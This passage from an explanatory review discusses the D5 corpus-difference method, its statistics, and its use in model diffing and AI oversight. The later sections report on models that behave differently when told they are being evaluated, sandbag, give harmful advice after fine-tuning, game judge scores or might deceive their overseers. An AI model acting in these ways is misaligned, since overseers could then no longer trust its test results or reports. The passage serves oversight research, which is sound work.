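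The validator was better at ranking the discoveries than at estimating the size of the differences. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.71 with the crowdworkers' ranking, but with only 13 discoveries, the true correlation could be from about 0.25 to 0.9. A user can reasonably read the discoveries with the highest $V'$ first, but the real differences will probably be less than half as large as $V'$ indicates.

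People still have to explain a discovery, and they can get the explanation wrong even when the discovery is right. Zhong and colleagues trained one model on MNLI and another on SNLI, two datasets for judging whether one sentence follows from another. They compared the MNLI examples that only the MNLI model got right with those that only the SNLI model got right. The system found that the second group more often had "an informal tone". The paper suggests that the MNLI model does better on informal examples because MNLI contains more informal language, but the reported result is that it did worse. Either the paper reports the difference in the wrong direction or the explanation doesn't fit.

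### False discoveries

When researchers run 21 tests, some may succeed by luck. Zhong and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the false discovery rate, meaning the share of accepted results that are false, on average. They set the limit at 10%. The procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q,$$

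where $p_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th smallest p-value, $m$ is the number of tests and $q$ is the limit. It then accepts the first $k$ results. This is more lenient than requiring every p-value to be below $q/m$, because it tolerates a few false results as long as there are enough true ones.

The researchers should probably have accepted 12 results instead of 13. With 21 tests and a limit of 10%, accepting 13 requires the thirteenth-smallest p-value to be at most $13/21 \times 0.10 = 0.062$, but it is 0.070. The twelfth is 0.029, well below its cut-off of 0.057. Accepting all 13 would have required a limit of about 11.4%. The error affects only the weakest discovery, the one for the headlines about disasters and crimes, which had a $V$ of 0.03.

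The 10% limit applies only to the 21 discoveries that people checked. The procedure requires a p-value based on human ratings for each discovery, and the other 3,275 don't have one. They passed only the system's own test, which allows for chance but not for the validator's mistakes. The rate of 13 out of 21 also isn't a fair estimate of the share of the rest that are true, because the researchers chose discoveries that seemed likely to pass.

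Choosing the discoveries by hand does not invalidate the 21 tests, because the crowdworkers read texts from the validation split, which the system had not used. The eight discoveries that failed may still be true. The researchers used $V'$ to decide how many texts people should read, and because $V'$ was usually too high, they may have collected too few ratings to detect some real differences.

### Repeats, expertise and causes

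Some of the 3,296 discoveries are paraphrases of each other. For example, on airline reviews the system reported complaints about rude, unprofessional staff as one discovery and complaints about rude, unhelpful staff as another. In the small trial on Wikipedia text, about a third of the valid hypotheses were variations on another valid one. Validity and relevance are scores for single hypotheses, so ten versions of one good discovery would all score well. Zhong and colleagues suggest that future measures should reward variety. It would be just as useful to know what the system misses, because on real problems a user can't tell whether five discoveries are all there is to find or a small part of it.

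Some predicates need an expert to judge them. Zhong and colleagues think it takes medical training to decide whether a report of drug use "mentions psychedelics, such as LSD and shrooms". Only a lawyer can reliably say whether a contract "contains a license grant that is irrevocable". The researchers left such predicates out of the human check, so the 13 discoveries are not evidence that the system works in medicine or law. The validator has a similar weakness because its extra training used crowdworkers' ratings. The researchers propose having experts judge the discoveries and train the validator.

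Even everyday predicates can be unclear. For example, "mentions people" may or may not apply to "I woke up this morning", which mentions one person. Zhong and colleagues propose having a language model rewrite the predicate more precisely, as in "mentions one or more humans".

The most serious risk is that users will mistake a correlation for a cause. Women's happy moments mentioned children or family more often than men's, but this doesn't show that family matters more to women's relationships, because women might mention people of all kinds more often. Suppose 60% of women's happy moments and 40% of men's mention another person, and 40% of these mention family in both groups. Then family appears in 24% of women's moments and 16% of men's. The difference gives a validity of 0.08, the same as the real result, even though women in this invented example are no more likely than men to choose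 family when they mention someone.

The raters may also contribute to the difference. If they associate women's activities with family, they may see family in an ambiguous text by a woman but not in a similar one by a man. More ratings from the same people would not remove this bias. Zhong and colleagues propose using language models to suggest rival explanations to test, such as "mentions people". They also warn that the system could reinforce social biases, and advise against using it to automate scientific discovery.

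A randomized experiment can help show what causes a difference between two sets of texts. *Causal Inference on Outcomes Learned from Text* (2025) compares texts from a treatment group and a control group. If researchers assign the treatment at random, it is the only systematic difference between the groups, whereas men and women, or two airlines' passengers, also differ in other ways.

The paper also checks whether the texts differ before trying to describe how. A language model predicted which group each new text came from with 86% accuracy, compared with 71% for always choosing the larger group. None of 10,000 random reshufflings of the labels produced as large an improvement. D5 already trains a classifier to choose texts for its prompts, so it could run a similar check on texts held back from training with little extra work.

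## Using the method to find out how AI models behave

Of the 675 problems in OpenD5, 131 come from machine learning. In some of them, two different language models wrote the two corpora. In others, one corpus holds the inputs a model handles correctly and the other holds those it gets wrong, so a good description of the difference shows where the model fails. Zhong and colleagues list these problems alongside others on airline reviews and rap lyrics, and make no argument about AI safety. Comparing two models' outputs to find systematic differences in their behaviour is now a research area of its own, called model diffing.

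An ordinary test measures only behaviour that its designers thought of. Model diffing compares models and aims to find behaviour that test designers did not anticipate. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) gives the example of a 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter its users, and suggests that comparing the update with the previous version could have exposed the problem before release.

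### The argument for oversight assistants

*Oversight Foundation Models* (Steinhardt, 2026) proposes training AI systems to investigate other AI systems and report back to people. Jacob Steinhardt co-wrote D5 and co-founded Transluce, an organisation that builds such tools. Oversight means finding out what an AI system does and judging whether it is acceptable. People do most of this work today, sometimes with help from a general-purpose chatbot. As models improve, their errors get harder to spot. A general-purpose chatbot will be better than people at spotting them only once AI in general is better than people, and Steinhardt considers that too late.

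Steinhardt argues that specialised assistants could get there sooner, because many oversight tasks are hard searches with easily checked answers. For example, it is hard to find a request that makes a coding assistant insert malware into a user's program, but easy to check whether a given request does so. A model can learn such a task by making many attempts, which another model checks, and being trained on the successes. He and his colleagues have trained models this way to search for prompts that bring out a chosen behaviour, such as harmful advice. They also trained a model with 8 billion parameters to describe what individual parts of a neural network respond to, and it did this better than the much larger GPT-4.

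D5 relies on the same principle, but Steinhardt does not cite the D5 paper in his argument, so the link is their shared structure and authorship. They also differ in use, since D5 describes what happened in existing texts, while searching for prompts can show what a model might do.

Critics object that some answers are hard to check. For example, a model might exploit a flaw in a test so cleverly that expert programmers miss it, or deliberately do poor work on safety research. Steinhardt replies that complicated properties should break down into simpler ones that an assistant can check separately.

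*Scalable Oversight for Advanced AI System*, a lecture by D5's first author, Zhong, describes a case where something similar worked. People with no experience of SQL, a language for querying databases, helped to choose between programs that OpenAI's Codex had written. They could not judge the programs, but they could look at a tiny table and say how old the youngest person in department A was. The system then favoured programs that gave the same answer. Accuracy rose from 59% for Codex's first choice to 75%, level with the experts who had originally labelled the data. This is encouraging for tasks where a small example exposes the mistake, but it is harder to think of one that would expose half-hearted safety research.

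Another objection is that a more capable model may learn to deceive its overseer, especially if developers use the overseer's verdicts in training. Using the overseer only for audits would give the model less to learn from, but would also make the overseer less useful. Steinhardt replies that a powerful enough overseer should catch the deception, but the objection is precisely that it might not. He adds that overseers can be much smaller than the leading models, and so are less likely to develop strange behaviour. That is less reassuring now that he reports training assistants with up to 1.1 trillion parameters.

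An assistant might also learn to give explanations that its judge scores highly, whether or not they are true. Steinhardt points out that his team scored explanations on how well they predicted real activity in the network, though he thinks some gaming of the score probably still happens. D5's small self-training experiment is a reason to take this risk seriously, since the model's own scores rose five times as much as people's ratings did.

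### Comparing answers to the same prompts

Model diffing has an advantage over most D5 problems because both models can answer the same prompts, so every text in one corpus has a partner in the other. *VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) uses these pairs to find "vibes", which are scales such as "formal to friendly". GPT-4o reads 20 pairs of answers, five at a time, and proposes scales. Two other models then judge which answer in each pair is further along each scale. They judge every pair twice, with the order of the answers swapped, and a verdict that changes with the order counts as a tie. The system then looks for new scales in the pairs whose answers it still can't tell apart.

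On real conversations, the vibes predicted which model had written an answer with 80% accuracy and which answer the user preferred with 61% accuracy. VibeCheck also found eight of the ten differences that human annotators had noticed between ChatGPT's answers and people's. One of the two it missed was that ChatGPT may make up facts. Dunlap and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o is bad at noticing the weaknesses of models like itself. VibeCheck may also have missed this difference because made-up facts look like real ones until someone checks them.

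Sparse autoencoders make the results depend less on which differences a proposer detects. As a language model processes a text, it produces long lists of numbers that are hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to represent each list as a combination of features from a very large set, and to rebuild the list from those features. Training penalises it for using many features at once, so each feature tends to stand for something recognisable, such as a mention of dogs.

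Jiang and colleagues run both models' answers through a third model that has such an autoencoder, with about 65,000 features. They count how often each feature is active in each set of answers and treat the largest gaps as candidate differences. Methods that use only language models cost two to eight times as much. When Jiang and colleagues told Gemini 2.5 Flash in the prompt that it was being evaluated, its answers to programming problems showed structured thinking 19 percentage points more often. This matters for oversight because test results are a poor guide to a model's usual behavior if it behaves differently when tested.

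Only 61,521 of the features have descriptions, possibly because Goodfire, the company that released the autoencoder, removed many harmful features. This gap is worrying because a safety team would want to keep those features most.

### Two altered models

In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues compared the autoencoder method with a language-model method similar to VibeCheck. Their method has a language model list the differences within every pair of answers, so the result doesn't depend on a few dozen texts. It then groups similar differences and summarises each group as a hypothesis, dropping any group in which fewer than 65% of the differences point to the same model.

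The researchers used 1,000 real user prompts and scored the hypotheses on 500 held-out prompts. They measured frequency, the share of prompts on which a judge model rates the behaviour as stronger in one answer than in the other. They also measured accuracy, the share of those cases in which the answer rated higher comes from the model that the hypothesis names.

The first altered model was a version of Qwen 2.5 fine-tuned on risky financial advice. Other researchers had shown that this training makes the model give bad advice on other subjects too. Both methods found the problem. The table shows some of their hypotheses about the altered model, with a combined score, explained below, and an "interest" rating from 1 to 5, averaged over three language models.

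| Hypothesis | Method | Frequency | Accuracy | Combined score | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives much shorter answers | Language model | 82.6% | 94.2% | 0.73 | 1.67 |
| Often gives false or invented information | Language model | 39.1% | 71.3% | 0.17 | 3.33 |
| Gives harmful or counter-intuitive advice, often as an overconfident solution | Autoencoder | 17.2% | 96.5% | 0.16 | 4.33 |
| Uses more connecting words in sentences that encourage harm | Autoencoder | 9.0% | 91.1% | 0.07 | 4.33 |
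| Gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | Language model | 3.4% | 100% | 0.03 | 2.67 |

The language-model method described the danger most plainly, but the three raters found that description less interesting than a remark about connecting words. A safety team should therefore not use such ratings to decide what to read first. Across all the experiments, the language-model method and the autoencoder had similar accuracy and frequency, but the language-model method gave more general descriptions, while the autoencoder picked up finer details.

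Both methods failed on the second altered model, a version of Gemma 2 fine-tuned to assume its user was female. They found only side effects of the fine-tuning, such as shorter and more repetitive answers. The assumption did appear when Kempf and colleagues asked what to wear to a wedding, so the fine-tuning had worked. However, only 57 of the 1,000 prompts seemed likely to bring it out. The researchers collected 200 answers to each from both models. Each model assumed a female user less than 7% of the time, with no significant difference between them. A test on 513 more suitable prompts gave the same result.

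The judge was also inconsistent. It treated the phrase "especially for women" as an assumption about the user in one answer but not in another that was nearly identical. The main problem was the choice of prompts, which produced answers where the difference was barely present, so a better proposer would not have found it.

The researchers also compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and found changes that Google had not documented. The share of answers containing tables rose from 0.7% to 13.9%, and the share with formatted equations rose from 5.2% to 11.1%. Simple pattern-matching confirmed both increases. These changes are harmless, but the researchers found them using only the access that any paying customer has.

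### Why one score is not enough

Suppose a behaviour has frequency $f$ and accuracy $a$. The judge picks the expected model on a share $fa$ of all prompts and the other model on a share $f(1-a)$. The difference is

$$fa - f(1-a) = f(2a-1).$$

For a yes-or-no predicate, this average equals D5's validity, because pairs cancel out when both answers fit the predicate or neither does. VibeCheck calculates the same average for its vibes.

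The harmful advice has $f = 0.034$ and $a = 1$, so it scores 0.034. A quirk that appears on every prompt but points to the right model only 51.7% of the time gets the same score, though the evidence for the harmful advice is much stronger. On 500 prompts, the harmful advice appeared 17 times and pointed to the right model every time. Coin flips would get all 17 right about once in 131,000 attempts. The quirk would point to the right model on about 258 of the 500 prompts, and coin flips would get at least that many right about a quarter of the time.

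VibeCheck discards any vibe that scores below 0.05, so it would discard both. D5's significance test would keep the harmful advice if the original model never gave any, since $t$ would be about 4.2 with 500 answers from each model. But the harmful advice would come last of the five discoveries in the table if a user sorted them by estimated validity. That order may suit an airline looking for common complaints. A safety team needs to see frequency and accuracy separately, and to consider how much harm the behaviour could do, which neither number measures.

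### Side effects of changing a model

Pope and colleagues look for unintended effects of altering a model. They group prompts by subject. For each group, a language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and writes one hypothesis about how the original and altered models differ. Another model reads the hypothesis and a single held-out answer, and gives a score for which of the two the answer seems to come from. The main measure is AUC, the chance that a random answer from one model scores higher than a random answer from the other, so an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

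To test the system, the researchers told one copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to adopt a persona and left another copy alone. They tested 36 personas four times each, using only prompts about other personas. In every run, at least one hypothesis described the planted persona, and on average 65% of the groups produced a matching one. This was easier than finding the hidden assumption about gender, because the researchers chose personas that show up clearly in open-ended answers.

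They then examined three real changes, using statements about personality and values, prompts about people and social groups, and questions about common misconceptions. The table shows how many hypotheses passed the held-out test, averaged over three runs.

| Change to the model | Personality and values (135 tested) | People and groups (50 tested) | Misconceptions (15 tested) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning distillation | 108 | 25 | 13 |
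| Knowledge editing | 41 | 37 | 13 |
| Unlearning | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

Reasoning distillation means training one model on another's worked solutions, here Llama 3.1 on DeepSeek-R1's. The distilled model stayed on the subject and reasoned step by step, as expected. It also supported human supervision more and rejected harm more consistently, while the original Llama sometimes entertained secrecy or gaining power. Pope and colleagues suggest that the effects of DeepSeek's training on human feedback carried over to the distilled model. But the original Llama seems to have been trained only to predict text, so training it on almost any well-behaved answers might have had a similar effect.

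Knowledge editing changes particular facts in a model by directly altering its weights. After ten edits, one of which involved the Albanian capital, Tirana, the model's responses kept drifting towards Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union, and it described entertainers as political figures. It was also more willing to justify harm or deception. A standard test that looks only at whether the model would answer "yes" or "no" showed almost no change, which illustrates what fixed tests can miss.

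Unlearning tries to remove a model's knowledge of a subject, in this case Harry Potter. The altered model left more blanks and made more factual errors when completing sentences about people, but the effect was mild (AUC at most 0.64). None of the 135 hypotheses about personality and values passed in any run, which is evidence that the system doesn't produce false differences when there is little to find.

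Each hypothesis cost about $0.09, so testing all 200 for one change would cost about $18. However, the hypotheses are often long and combine several claims. One accurate claim may be enough to identify the model, so a hypothesis can pass even if parts of it are wrong. D5's shorter predicates are easier to check in this respect.

### Rare behaviours and hidden changes

D5's proposer reads about 250 texts from each corpus. If a model misbehaves in one answer in a thousand, the chance that 250 random answers include even one example is

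$$1 - 0.999^{250} \approx 0.22.$$

A chatbot that misbehaves in one of every thousand answers would misbehave a thousand times a day if it gave a million answers a day. A sample would need about 3,000 of its answers to have a 95% chance of including at least one example, and a proposer could easily overlook a single example. Passing D5's significance test would take about 9,500 answers from each model, even if the comparison model never misbehaved. D5's classifier may help by picking out unusual texts, but only if the misbehaviour makes them stand out.

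One response is to search for the behaviour instead of waiting for it to appear. Transluce's *Foundation Models for Oversight* proposes turning oversight questions into short programs. To test whether a model sandbags, or deliberately underperforms, a program gives it the same tasks with and without a label announcing a safety evaluation. Another model rates the answers out of ten, and the program checks whether the label lowers the average by more than 1.5 points. An assistant looks for the kinds of task where this happens. Unlike D5, which looks for differences between two given corpora, the assistant is given a difference and looks for prompts that produce it.

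Transluce plans to train the assistant on the results of about 100,000 such programs, and argues that these results can never be wrong because they come from running the programs. But many of the programs use a language model as a judge, so the assistant would learn to reproduce the judge's mistakes.

*Diff Mining* (2026) compares the probabilities that two models assign to possible next words, rather than their finished answers. Fine-tuning can shift these probabilities slightly even on unrelated text, so the method might reveal a change such as the hidden assumption about gender. But when Kempf and colleagues tried a related method on the two Gemini versions, they found mostly formatting differences.

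Jiralerspong and Bricken use a crosscoder, which learns a common set of features for two models. Their version also reserves some features for each model alone. Without any instructions about which differences to look for, it found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen3 and one for American exceptionalism in Llama 3.1. Adjusting these features changed the models' answers as expected. In tests with known answers, this design found more of the real differences but also reported more false ones, a tradeoff the researchers consider worthwhile for a safety audit.

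*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of such methods, recommends treating these findings as hypotheses, because fine-tuning can change how a model represents a concept without adding a new concept. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explores a way to describe internal differences directly in words and examines when those descriptions can be trusted.

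According to Jiralerspong and Bricken, Anthropic used model diffing in its safety assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to track how behaviour reflecting awareness of evaluations emerged during training. That work compared the model's internal activity, whereas the methods Kempf and colleagues studied compare only answers. Kempf and colleagues consider these methods too little tested to serve as safety audits on their own.
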